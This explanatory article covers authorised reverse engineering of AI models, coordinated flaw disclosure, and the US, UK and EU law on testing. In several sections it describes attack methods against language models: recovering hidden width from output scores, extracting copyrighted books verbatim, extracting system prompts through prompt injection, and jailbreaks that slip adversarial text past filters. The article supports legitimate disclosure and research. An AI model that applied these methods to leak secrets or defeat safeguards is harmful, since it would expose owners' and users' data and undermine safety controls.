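# Authorised reverse engineering of AI models and coordinated disclosure of their flaws

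## Reverse engineering, model flaws and coordinated disclosure

In authorised reverse engineering of an AI model, people who do not have the model's design documents study the finished model, with its owner's permission, to learn how it works and where it fails. If they find a failure that could hurt someone, they usually follow coordinated disclosure, which means they tell the owner first, allow a limited time for a fix, and then publish. The owner is the company that develops a model and controls access to it. A tester is anyone who examines a model for flaws, with or without the owner's permission.

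Coordinated disclosure developed in software security, where a fault is usually in a particular piece of code and the vendor can correct it. AI models only partly fit this pattern. Most of the models discussed here are large language models, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and power chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

### What a tester can work out

Most outsiders have black-box access, which means they can send a model inputs and read its outputs. This is enough to recover a good deal of information about the model. White-box access adds the model's weights (the numbers set in training) and its internal activity while it runs.

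In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues established the internal width of two older OpenAI models for less than $20 in queries: 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage. The width, h, is the number of values that a model carries into its last layer. That layer multiplies the values by a fixed matrix to produce a score for every token in the vocabulary, which may contain 100,000 tokens. The list of scores can therefore vary in only h independent directions, however long it is. A tester can find h by collecting lists for random prompts and counting those that are not linear combinations of earlier ones. The count rises until it reaches h, then stops. On Pythia 1.4B, an open model of known width, it stopped at 2,048. Commercial interfaces returned only part of each list, so the team had to reconstruct the rest from further queries.

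Models can also reproduce their training data. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the opening of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* with a plain instruction to continue it word for word, then repeatedly asked for more. The model returned 76.8 per cent of the book in long, nearly verbatim passages. Most of the team's trials, on eleven books in copyright and several models, yielded 10 per cent or less, so the higher figure does not indicate how much of an ordinary book a model retains.

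Hidden instructions are a third target. A company that deploys a chatbot normally places a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before anything the user types. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) gathers 407 of these prompts from 62 companies. Outsiders had extracted or pieced together most of the prompts. For five Claude models, the paper compares the text Anthropic publishes with the text users had recovered. The published prompts averaged 3,080 words and the recovered ones 20,215, with most of the extra length consisting of instructions for using tools. The researchers could not verify the recovered texts, although four of the five contain between 76 and 94 per cent of the published wording.

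A model's owner occasionally settles such doubts. Late in 2025 a user, Richard Weiss, got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document about its values that it had learned in training. Willison (2026) recounts in *Claude's new constitution* that Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed the document was part of the training process, and that the company later released the full text.

Ordinary use of a model reveals the rules that its safeguards follow. A safeguard is a measure that stops a model from giving harmful help, such as training it to refuse or adding a separate filter. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) asked models from OpenAI and DeepSeek at regular intervals to repeat the same Wikipedia text on 421 social issues. Refusal rates ranged from 1.2 to 3.9 per cent. In August 2025 GPT-4.1 began to refuse far more text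 about Israel, a change that OpenAI had not announced. Repeated queries can date such a change, but the reason for it remains a guess. It is easier to judge how completely outsiders can reconstruct the rules when the model is open and its safety training data is public. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) used 1,000 prompts to recover 31 of 36 refused topics from such a model.

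Studying a model's internal mechanisms generally requires white-box access. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a small network that learned to add numbers that wrap round like hours on a clock, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. The network treats each number as an angle on a circle and adds the two angles using trigonometric formulas, doing this on several circles at once. The sums wrap round automatically because a full turn leads back to the start. The network's answers alone would not reveal this method, since any correct method of addition gives the same answers.

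### Flaws, vulnerabilities and incidents

A flaw is any reproducible behaviour or weakness of a model that can cause harm. A security vulnerability is one kind of flaw. The CVE programme, the catalogue of publicly known software vulnerabilities that the MITRE Corporation manages, uses the term only for a weakness that someone can exploit to damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines an incident as a real-world event that has resulted in harm, loss or a breach of policy.

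A medical chatbot that occasionally recommends a dangerous dose has a flaw, even if no attacker is involved. If a stranger can make the chatbot reveal a patient's messages, it also has a vulnerability. If a patient takes the dangerous dose and falls ill, that is an incident.

Whether a company will accept a report often depends on how the flaw is labelled. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, read the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. Of these vendors, 36 per cent had no channel for reports and only 18 per cent mentioned AI risks. Among the policies that did mention AI risks, 90 per cent accepted reports of model extraction (copying a model through its outputs), but only 27 per cent accepted reports of jailbreaks (prompts that make a model's safeguards fail) and 17 per cent accepted reports of hallucinations (confident falsehoods). The person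 who discovers the dangerous dose may therefore have nowhere to report it, even if they have documented it well.

### Who does the testing

*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, by Longpre and Appel, groups testers by their relationship to the model's owner. First-party testers are the owner's staff, second-party testers are outsiders under contract to the owner, and third-party, or independent, testers have no contract. Longpre and Appel acknowledge grey areas between these groups, and Carlini's team fell into one. Most of the team worked at Google DeepMind, so they were insiders for Google's models and outsiders for OpenAI's, but one co-author worked at OpenAI.

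An independent tester can have the owner's permission without a contract if the owner has published a policy that allows the work. Some of these policies include a safe harbour, which is a promise not to sue good-faith testers or close their accounts.

### How software security arrived at the embargo

On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris Jr., a graduate student at Cornell, released a self-copying program onto the internet, as described in a paper for GIAC, which certifies security professionals. The Morris worm prompted DARPA, the US Department of Defense's research agency, to form the Computer Emergency Response Team, according to APRICOT's *The Beginning of the CERT Coordination Center*. The team became the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. It has acted as a coordinator since 1988, passing reports from the people who find vulnerabilities to the vendors who can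 fix them. CERT/CC's *Why We Wrote This Guide* describes its founding charter as making it a central point for identifying and correcting vulnerabilities.

A coordinator still has to decide when to tell the public. Publishing immediately alerts attackers as well as users, but waiting for the vendor leaves users exposed for as long as the vendor delays. As a compromise, CERT/CC (2000) decided in October 2000 to publish every vulnerability 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed. It could publish sooner if attackers were already exploiting the vulnerability, or later if the fix required changing an established standard. The period during which a report is kept from the public is called an embargo.

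CERT/CC argued that 45 days was already difficult for a large organisation to meet and that a shorter deadline would not help. It also opposed keeping vulnerabilities secret until a fix appeared, because people who found them and saw no responsible route to publication often felt that they had to go public to make the vendor act. CERT/CC declined to distribute exploits, the working code for an attack, because it judged that far fewer people benefit from such code than suffer from it.

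The policy did not end the argument. In 2001 the Code Red worm spread through a hole in Microsoft's web server that the security firm eEye had already described in an advisory, and critics complained that the advisory was too detailed. Levy (2001), in *Full Disclosure is a necessary evil*, defended full publication because it gives everyone a chance to close the hole. Culp (2001), who managed Microsoft's security response centre, replied in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* that the security community was handing out blueprints for weapons. A month later Schneier (2001), in *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure*, described Microsoft as leading a campaign to restrict information about vulnerabilities. The two sides disagreed about whether defenders or attackers make better use of the details, and neither had much data.

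Practice lagged behind the policy. Christey (2002), in *it's all about timing*, reported a rough, informal count of about 350 researcher reports from early that year. In roughly half, the researcher had published without telling the vendor, and about a fifth of those included complete exploit code. Christey had not recorded who the researchers were. According to CERT/CC, most vendors and researchers in traditional computing have since settled on giving the vendor some time before publication, now commonly 90 days.

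### Extending disclosure beyond security

Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, proposed extending this system to the wider class of model flaws. They observed that many of the most serious complaints about AI systems, such as bias against a group of people, fall outside the definition of a vulnerability, so the existing system did not cover them. They defined a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope of a model's design, and asked owners to record both in a model card, the document that describes a model and its uses. For example, the owner of an image generator might specify that its pictures should be safe for children and free of demographic bias.

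Under their scheme, a reporter submits sample inputs with the outputs that violate the commitments in the card. The owner checks that the samples support the report and then decides whether the behaviour is in scope. If the owner rejects the report, the reporter can appeal to an independent panel, which can examine confidential data that the owner would not show the reporter. An automatic check repeats the test on later versions, in case the flaw returns.

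The obvious weakness is that the owner sets the standard, so a company that promises little will have few reportable flaws. Cattell and colleagues noted that the model card for one Mistral model was too sparse for the process to work. They proposed a "common use" clause, under which once enough people use a model for some purpose, flaws in that use become reportable even if the card never mentioned it. They did not set the threshold. Longpre and colleagues avoid the problem by also counting breaches of implicit policies, which covers more cases but leaves more room for dispute. They have also built an open-source reporting form, FLARE-AI. In July 2026, Carnegie Mellon University announced the form's connection to CERT/CC's coordination platform in *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*.

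### Where model flaws depart from software bugs

A typical software bug appears whenever someone supplies the right input. A language model's output is usually partly random, so the same prompt may produce a harmless answer many times and then a harmful one. If the harmful answer has probability p on each attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one in a thousand, a tester who tries the prompt 100 times has about a 10 per cent chance of seeing the flaw. If a million users each sent that prompt once, about a thousand of them would get the harmful answer.

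People also expect these systems to make some errors. Cattell and colleagues point out that a spam filter's owner learns almost nothing from a single junk email that gets through, but that an easy method for getting past the filter is worth reporting, and that some outputs are unacceptable even once. Longpre and Appel recommend that reports of flaws in a model's outputs state how often the bad output appears.

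Flaws in a model are also harder to repair than flaws in ordinary code. A programmer can rewrite a faulty line, but what a model has learned is spread across its weights, so the owner may have to retrain it, change its architecture or narrow its stated purpose. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found that patches for machine-learning vulnerabilities often work only partly while costing money or reducing performance. Ahmed and colleagues told Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI about their book extraction in September 2025 and waited 90 days, after which the method still worked on some of the systems. The leak that Carlini and colleagues found was easier to fix because it depended on what the interface returned, so OpenAI and Google could change their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive.

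A flaw found in one company's model also often affects its competitors' models, because the companies build and train them in similar ways. Shared code causes a related problem in ordinary software, but that code has a maintainer. CERT/CC once issued a notice about a weakness common to all classifiers (programs that sort inputs into categories) trained by gradient descent, the standard training method. It asks who could have received the report. The inventors of gradient descent do not run the affected products, and nobody has a list of the companies that do.

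An owner that fixes a flaw in its own model and then publishes the flaw may expose other models that share it. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities*, an undated statement, calls for developers to disclose significant risks to one another and mentions a pilot with other laboratories. But Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass the reports they receive to competitors. In practice, the tester has to notify each company separately or find a coordinator to do it.

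The last difference is that an owner cannot recall model weights that anyone can download, because the copies sit on computers it does not control. An owner that hosts its model can change it for every user at once, or withdraw it. By late November 2025, for example, Ahmed and colleagues could no longer find Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models they had tested, in Anthropic's chat application. An owner that has released its weights can offer a better version, but anyone who wants the flaw can keep the old one. The problem is milder for installed software, where some devices never receive their updates but the user of a faulty device normally wants it repaired. An embargo gives businesses that run an open-weight model time to add filters or change versions, but flawed copies remain in circulation afterwards.

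### The order of the work

In an authorised project, the tester first gets permission to test, which sets what they may do. They then measure how often a flaw appears, because an owner needs this information to rank it. Next, they notify every affected owner. The fix has a deadline, after which the tester may publish even if the repair is incomplete.

Carlini and colleagues followed a similar process. They obtained OpenAI's approval before extracting the last layers of its models, confirmed with the company that the method had worked, and deleted the data. They notified every service they knew to be vulnerable, as well as several popular ones that were not, in case a variant of the attack worked on them. The published paper records the defences that OpenAI and Google had added by then.

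## What the law allows with and without the owner's permission

Four bodies of law apply to testing somebody else's model. Computer misuse law forbids access the owner has not authorised. Copyright law forbids breaking the technical locks on protected works. Trade secret law protects confidential business information, and contract law enforces the terms the tester accepted to use the model. The owner's permission removes most of the risk under computer misuse and copyright law. But it usually requires the tester to promise secrecy, which can increase the risk under trade secret and contract law.

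Suppose four people send the same thousand prompts to one company's hosted chatbot. Some try to extract its system prompt and the rest are jailbreaks. An auditor sends them under a contract with the owner. A bounty participant sends them under the rules of the owner's bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. An account holder has paid for ordinary access and accepted the standard terms, but has no other permission. The fourth sender is a thief using a customer's API key, the secret code that lets the customer's software connect to the model.

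### Access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986 is the main US law against hacking. It criminalises obtaining information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorised access. The victim can also sue, though it must show at least $5,000 in damages, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. A thousand prompts may cost only a few dollars to process, but the statute counts the reasonable cost of investigating and responding to an intrusion, so an owner that hires specialists can reach the threshold quickly. Prosecutors do not need to show any such loss for the basic offence.

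The Supreme Court narrowed the offence in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). It held that Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had not exceeded his authorised access when he took money to look up a licence plate in a police database that he used for his work. *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Ropes & Gray, explains that people exceed their access when they take information from off-limits parts of a computer, such as restricted files or databases, but not when they use permitted information for an improper purpose. The Court compared access to a gate that is either up or down. By the same reasoning, good motives do not authorise someone to enter off-limits parts of a computer.

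In a footnote, the Court left open whether only a technical barrier can close the gate or whether a contract or policy can also do so. This is the main uncertainty for the account holder, who is clearly allowed to use the chatbot but knows that the owner wants the system prompt kept private. A defendant could argue that a chatbot exists to receive text and return text, so a refusal is an unreliable tendency of the model and not a barrier around a restricted area. The owner could compare this to SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types database commands into an ordinary web form and gets back other customers' records. Those records are not public just because anyone may use the form. The comparison is much stronger for a prompt that makes a chatbot return another user's messages than for one that makes it write an insult.

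An owner can also withdraw authorisation. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), Power Ventures had collected people's Facebook data with their consent. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that breaking a website's terms of use does not by itself violate the CFAA, but that Power Ventures had no authorisation once Facebook had told it in writing to stop. Judge Maxine Chesney relied on that decision in March 2026, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). Amazon had sent the AI company Perplexity a similar letter, and she barred Perplexity from using its shopping assistant on Amazon even though Amazon's customers had directed the assistant to use their accounts.

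The Ninth Circuit lifted her order on 4 August 2026. It held that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers, because the customers had done so, using the assistant as a tool. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, called the original decision "shockingly poor" and welcomed the reversal. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a weekly bulletin from disclose.io on law and security research, points out that the ruling leaves responsibility with the person who runs an automated tool. All four testers are therefore responsible for their prompts, whether they type them or use a script to send them. The law firm ZwillGen notes that the court did not consider whether Perplexity lacked authorisation or whether Amazon had met the $5,000 threshold. The *Power Ventures* rule on written warnings still applies, and an account holder who ignores such a warning,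 or returns under another name after a ban, takes a much greater risk than one who has only broken the terms.

Since May 2022, the U.S. Department of Justice has instructed federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the CFAA. *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases* defines such research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw or vulnerability in good faith. The work must also avoid harm to individuals and the public. The policy was still in the department's manual for prosecutors in May 2026.

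The Justice Department's charging policy governs only its own prosecutors. Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* pointed out that the policy has no effect on civil claims, so an owner can still sue a tester whom the department would not prosecute. States have their own computer crime laws, and a later administration could withdraw the policy without Congress's approval. The policy's wording also fits AI models badly. The flaw in the medical chatbot that sometimes recommends a dangerous dose may not count as a *security* flaw, so a tester who investigates it has to hope that a prosecutor would treat safety research the same way as security research.

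In August 2026, a US presidential memorandum allowed approved companies to carry out cyber operations against foreign criminal organisations. Two officials must sign off each operation, and each company must post a bond of at least $1 million. *Policy Pulse* (2026) reported that the memorandum doesn't amend the CFAA or offer good-faith researchers a safe harbour.

The auditor and the bounty participant do not need these arguments while they stay within their scope, because the owner has given them permission. The arguments fail for the thief, because the stolen key gives access only to the customer. The customer also pays for the thousand prompts, so it would be difficult to describe the test as one that avoids harm.

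### Digital locks and copyright

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids circumventing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, such as the encryption on a film disc. The statute defines circumvention as bypassing the measure "without the authority of the copyright owner". The auditor has that authority by contract, and the bounty participant has it if the programme's rules permit testers to bypass safeguards. Every three years the US Copyright Office considers requests for temporary exemptions, and one existing exemption covers good-faith security research.

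In the round that ended in October 2024, a petitioner asked for an exemption to study bias in generative AI models. Supporters, including the bug bounty company HackerOne and a group of academic researchers, wanted the exemption to cover other kinds of harmful output too. They feared that the security exemption would not protect someone who manipulated a model into discriminating by race, for example. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), they complained of barriers such as compulsory accounts, limits on the number of queries and safeguards that block certain inputs. The academics said that testers often have to get past these safeguards, for instance by adding adversarial text to a prompt that a filter would otherwise catch.

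The opponents included an association of app developers and the bodies that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs. The disc licensors worried that the exemption would extend to any player with AI features. Their stronger objection was that the supporters had not shown that they needed to break any lock. In their view, the researchers' obstacle was contracts. A lawyer for a group of copyright owners told the hearing that the Office "can't immunize researchers from terms of service violations and contract liability".

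The Register of Copyrights, who heads the Office, largely agreed with them. She accepted that the research was important and probably did not infringe copyright, but found that section 1201 was not the obstacle. The models ran as hosted services, so their owners could close a researcher's account or restrict its use whatever section 1201 allowed. She also thought it unlikely that the research involved circumvention. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024) records that the Librarian of Congress adopted her recommendation in full. NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that the Office must consult, had supported enabling the research.

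The researchers did not get the exemption, but the reasoning behind the decision is useful to them. In *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law welcomed that reasoning, under which jailbreak prompts do not violate section 1201 on their own, and neither does opening a new account after the owner has closed the old one. The Center supported the exemption, so it had an interest in reading the decision generously, but its reading follows from the Register's second reason. That reading covers only section 1201, and opening a new account after a ban may still count as unauthorised access under the CFAA.

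Courts do not have to follow the Copyright Office's ruling, and owners can still sue under section 1201. In February 2025, four months after the ruling, the medical AI company OpenEvidence accused a competitor of violating the DMCA in a lawsuit about prompts. The ruling was about hosted models. If a phone maker encrypts a model's weights and stores them on the handset, a tester who decrypts them is doing something much closer to what section 1201 forbids, and would probably need the security research exemption or the owner's consent. US courts have disagreed about whether a thief who uses another person's valid password is circumventing anything, since the password opens the lock in the normal way.

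A new round is under way. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) announced on 28 October 2026 that the Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which was opposed and must go through the full process again. The security research exemption should therefore continue until October 2030. The Office has sorted the contested exemption and the requests for new or wider ones into ten classes, and AI research will gain separate protection in this round only if one of those classes covers it. Supporters must submit evidence by 7 December 2026 and opponents by 22 February 2027, with replies due a month later.

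### Trade secrets and OpenEvidence's system prompt

US trade secret law protects information that is valuable because competitors do not know it, if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A person breaks the law by acquiring such information through improper means, which include theft, misrepresentation and breach of a duty of secrecy. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 excludes reverse engineering from improper means, so anyone may buy a competitor's engine and take it apart. The same principle favours a tester who works out a model's width from its ordinary outputs, as Carlini's team did, unless the tester gained access by deceit or had promised to keep the information secret.

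OpenEvidence, which runs a chatbot for doctors, made an early attempt to apply these rules to prompts when it sued a competitor, Pathway Medical. Its complaint alleged that Pathway had used stolen credentials to enter the service and had carried out dozens of prompt injection attacks (inputs written to override a model's instructions) to obtain the chatbot's system prompt and build a copy of the product. The claims were theft of trade secrets, violations of the CFAA and the DMCA, breach of contract and unfair competition.

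According to JD Supra's *Defending the Algorithm*, Pathway argued that sending prompts through a public interface is lawful reverse engineering. In a later brief, Pathway Medical (2025) argued that OpenEvidence had not identified any trade secret, that the CFAA does not apply to public websites, and that OpenEvidence had no valid claim under its own terms of use.

The trade secret claim depended partly on whether a system prompt can be secret. Rutledge (2025), writing about a similar suit that OpenEvidence brought against Doximity, a network for doctors, asked whether details that a model freely provides can qualify. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) notes that under the statute, information does not qualify if others can readily ascertain it by proper means. An owner that puts its instructions in a program open to strangers takes an obvious risk, and the collection that Patsakis and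 colleagues made suggests that such instructions often don't stay secret. But the difficulty of extraction ought to matter. A prompt that any user can get by asking once is readily ascertainable, while one that takes dozens of disguised attempts from somebody posing as a doctor has a better claim to protection. The false identity would count against the tester in any case.

No court reached an answer, because OpenEvidence dropped the case in October 2025, after Doximity announced that August that it was buying Pathway. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reported that the dismissal was without prejudice, which leaves OpenEvidence free to bring the claims again, and that OpenEvidence planned to pursue them in its suit against Doximity. The case is weak guidance for independent testers anyway, since OpenEvidence accused a commercial rival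 of copying its product, and a tester who reports a leaked prompt to the owner has not used it to compete. Publishing the whole prompt could still destroy its value as a secret, which adds to the legal risk for a tester who obtained it by doubtful means.

The account holder has a reasonable defence if they gave their real details and relied on ordinary access. The thief has almost none, because they got the information with a stolen credential. The auditor's permission can bring a duty of secrecy that the account holder may not have. An audit contract often gives access to internal documents or weights in return for a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a promise not to reveal specified information. If the auditor then publishes that information, the owner can sue for breach of the NDA and for misuse of a trade secret, even though the access was lawful.

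### What a breach of the terms can lead to

Most owners set terms of service for their models, and these commonly forbid reverse engineering. The Hacking Policy Council, an industry group that supported the DMCA exemption, told the Copyright Office that some terms also forbid bypassing safety mechanisms or limit how many queries a user may send. The account holder's thousand prompts may therefore breach the contract even if they break no other law. The terms bind only people who accepted them, usually by clicking a button when they opened an account, so they do not apply to a journalist who reads the tester's findings but never used the service.

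A breach of contract is not a crime, but the owner can close the account, ask a court to order the tester to stop, or sue for any resulting loss. The provable loss may be small for a thousand prompts that the tester has paid for, and losing the account can harm the tester more. Academic researchers told the Copyright Office that the risk of losing an account deters people who need it for other work, and the Hacking Policy Council reported complaints about suspensions with no opportunity to appeal.

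Contract claims can still succeed where claims under hacking law fail. The data company hiQ persuaded the Ninth Circuit in 2022 that collecting public profiles from LinkedIn was probably not access "without authorization". Later that year the trial court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the dispute ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ. The August 2026 decision on Perplexity likewise left Amazon free to pursue contract claims. OpenEvidence also sued another company, Veracity Health, alleging that it had violated OpenEvidence's terms of service to get at OpenEvidence's product. The two sides settled in the autumn of 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025), so this case too produced no ruling on whether the terms were enforceable.

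A bounty programme can remove the problem if its rules take priority over the standard terms and include a safe harbour. In January 2026 HackerOne published a common safe-harbour framework for AI research (SiliconANGLE, *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor*, 2026). An owner can also declare that it authorises the testing, which weakens any criminal case, but it cannot bind prosecutors or other companies.

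### The Computer Misuse Act in the United Kingdom

Section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to cause a computer to perform a function in order to gain access to a program or data, if the access is unauthorised and the person knows it. Access is unauthorised when the person has no right to control it and no consent from somebody who does. An auditor or bounty participant therefore commits no offence under section 1 if they have consent from a person or company with the power to give it. A business that builds a product on another company's model may be able to permit tests of its own application, but not attacks on the model owner's systems.

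Good intentions do not help a tester who lacks consent. The Act prohibits unauthorised access regardless of intent or motive, according to NCC Group, a security firm that campaigns for reform. The thief clearly commits the offence, but the account holder's position depends on what the owner's consent covers. That consent plainly covers asking the chatbot questions. However, a system prompt is data, and an owner could argue that it never consented to users accessing it. It would then matter whether the tester knew the access was unauthorised, and terms that expressly forbid extraction would make it hard to claim ignorance.

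The government has promised to change this. Computer Weekly reported that on 3 December 2025 Dan Jarvis, the security minister, announced plans for a "statutory defence" for researchers who find and share vulnerabilities. Such a defence would let a researcher who met its conditions avoid conviction, although the access would still be unauthorised. MPs pressed for more detail in February 2026. During a committee debate on a cyber security bill, the Conservative spokesman Ben Spencer proposed a clause that would have required ministers to review the need for a defence within twelve months, according to TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 18* (2026). The day before, Jarvis had said in reply to a written question that a review of the Act was still under way, as Parallel Parliament's *Cybersecurity* (2026) records.

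Jen Ellis, who advises the government on cyber policy, told The Record that researchers had hoped for a general defence or safe harbour for good-faith research, but that the proposal as of May 2026 was "much narrower". Until Parliament passes a defence, the 1990 rule applies to tests of AI models as it does to tests of any other computer system.

Researchers' accounts suggest that an uncertain law can suppress reports of flaws even when nobody goes to court. *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* (Pisaniello, Park and Thomas, 2026) collects accounts of the US and UK statutes. Some researchers said they had abandoned projects, kept flaws to themselves or left the field. One said armed police arrived after the researcher emailed people to warn them of a security incident. The accounts do not establish how common such experiences are.

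### Studying software in the European Union

Under the EU's Software Directive of 2009, anyone with the right to use a copy of a program may observe, study and test how it works without the owner's permission. They must do this while running the program in ways their licence allows, and their purpose must be to find out the ideas and principles behind it. Any contract term that takes this right away is void. The directive has separate rules for taking a program apart to recover its code, which it permits mainly to make other software work with the program. The United Kingdom wrote similar rules into its copyright law and kept them after leaving the EU.

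This right is hard to apply to AI models. The directive refers to a copy of a program, but the account holder in the example only has a connection to a chatbot that runs on the owner's computers. A court might still apply the right to the hosted service by analogy. Someone who downloads an open-weight model does have a copy, but it is unclear whether the weights are a computer program. The code that runs the model is one, but no programmer wrote the weights as instructions. If the directive does not cover the weights, neither does its ban on contrary terms, and a licence that forbids reverse engineering may be valid.

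The Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 is broader in that it covers any product or object. It treats observing, studying, disassembling or testing a product as a lawful way to acquire a secret if the product is publicly available, or if the tester possesses it lawfully and has no valid duty to refrain from acquiring the secret. The directive's introduction adds that a contract can restrict reverse engineering, except where other law limits such terms. A chatbot that anyone can use looks like a publicly available product, which strengthens an account holder's case for testing it. It is less clear that OpenEvidence's service, which was for medical professionals, would qualify. The directive also protects people who reveal wrongdoing to protect the public interest, which might cover a tester who exposes an owner's false claims about safety.

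Neither directive excuses unauthorised access. Another EU directive, from 2013, requires member states to punish intentional access to a computer system without right when the person infringes a security measure, at least in cases that are not minor. It covers the thief. Whether it covers the account holder is uncertain, because a court would have to decide whether a model's training to refuse is a security measure. *Van Buren* left a similar uncertainty in the United States.

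Some member states go further and protect researchers who had no permission. Since February 2023, Belgian law has allowed people to look for vulnerabilities without the owner's consent if they have no intent to harm, do no more than necessary, and report promptly to the owner and the national cyber security authority. Portugal adopted a similar rule in December 2025. SecurityBrief UK's *Campaign urges UK cyber law reform to back researchers* (2026) reports that the CyberUp Campaign, which wants a legal defence for researchers in British law, argued in April 2026 that such reforms had left the United Kingdom behind.

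Latvia published its own draft on 29 July 2026. It would let researchers probe the systems of essential and important service providers and of critical infrastructure operators, with access only to the data they need to find a vulnerability. Organisations could not use programme rules to narrow the right to disclose. *Policy Pulse* criticised the draft because protection would depend partly on what happened to the system and not on what the researcher intended. A careful tester could lose protection if a fragile server crashed. The draft also leaves the criminal code unchanged and relies on an explanatory note to say that permitted research would not be an offence. Neither prosecutors nor courts have to follow the note. The consultation closed on 28 August.

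All these national rules concern vulnerabilities in computer systems. A tester who makes a chatbot reveal a patient's messages could probably rely on them in countries that have them, but a tester who shows that the chatbot gives worse advice to women may have no statutory protection.

### The four testers compared

The table shows how these rules apply to the thousand prompts if the auditor and the bounty participant stay within their agreed scope, and the account holder has given a true name and received no warning or ban.

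| Law | Contracted auditor | Bounty participant | Ordinary account holder | Thief with a stolen key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US computer misuse (CFAA) | Authorised | Authorised | May use the chatbot; extracting hidden data is a grey area | Unauthorised; faces prosecution and a civil suit |
| US digital locks (section 1201) | Has the owner's authority | Has authority if the rules allow bypassing safeguards | Prompts alone are probably lawful | Prompts alone are probably lawful; courts disagree about borrowed credentials |
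| US trade secrets | Access is lawful; the NDA limits use and publication | Access is lawful; programme rules may limit publication | Reverse engineering is a good defence without deceit or a duty of secrecy | Acquisition is probably improper |
| Contract | The audit contract sets the limits | Programme rules may override the standard terms | Probable breach if the terms ban the test; may lose the account | May never have accepted the terms; the owner has other claims |
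| UK Computer Misuse Act | No offence, because the owner consents | No offence, because the owner consents | Depends on what the owner consented to and what the tester knew | Offence, whatever the motive |
| EU law | Lawful access | Lawful access | Right to study a hosted model is uncertain | Access without right |

A tester can move from authorised to unauthorised testing during a project. Suppose the bounty rules cover the public chatbot but exclude the company's internal tools. If one of the thousand prompts makes the chatbot open an internal database, the participant has reached a system that the owner did not authorise them to test. Stopping at once and reporting the discovery would support a claim that the access was accidental, but copying the records to prove the flaw exists would undermine that claim. Under the CFAA, a participant who copied them might have no better defence than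 a stranger who had broken in.

A company's contract or bounty policy also does not authorise testing of a competitor's models. A tester who finds a transferable flaw, one that also works on other owners' models, will want to know which models it affects. If the tester tries the same prompts on a competitor's model through a personal subscription, the tester is an ordinary account holder under the competitor's terms, even if the only purpose is to find out whom to warn.

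## Whether testing without permission can be ethical

A tester who breaks a competitor's terms only to find out whom to warn is not necessarily doing anything wrong. An account holder who uses a forbidden prompt to discover that a medical chatbot recommends a dangerous dose, and reports it, may protect many patients. Permission is also not enough to make a test ethical. It would be wrong for the chatbot's owner to authorise a trial in which it gave real patients dangerous doses to see whether they noticed, even if a contract allowed it.

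USENIX, which runs a leading security conference, asks researchers to consider whether their work is legal as well as ethical. Its guidelines draw on *The Menlo Report* (Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues, 2012), which adapts the ethics of medical research to computing. The first three of the report's four principles are respect for persons, which means letting people decide whether to take part; beneficence, which means weighing probable benefits against harms; and justice, which means sharing both fairly. The fourth, respect for law and the public interest, extends to contracts, so breaching an owner's terms counts against a test. But the report recognises that laws can work against the public interest. Researchers who break such a law need a defensible reason and must accept the consequences.

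### The owner's consent

One reason to require the owner's consent is that careless testing can harm customers. A hosted model usually serves many customers at once and may store their conversations, so a careless test can slow the service, corrupt its records or expose somebody's messages. The owner, unlike an outsider, knows how the system fits together and can halt a test that goes wrong. Asking every user for consent would be impractical, and *The Menlo Report* accepts that a service provider may sometimes consent on its customers' behalf. The Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics (ACM, 2018) adds that public access to a system does not by itself imply authorisation.

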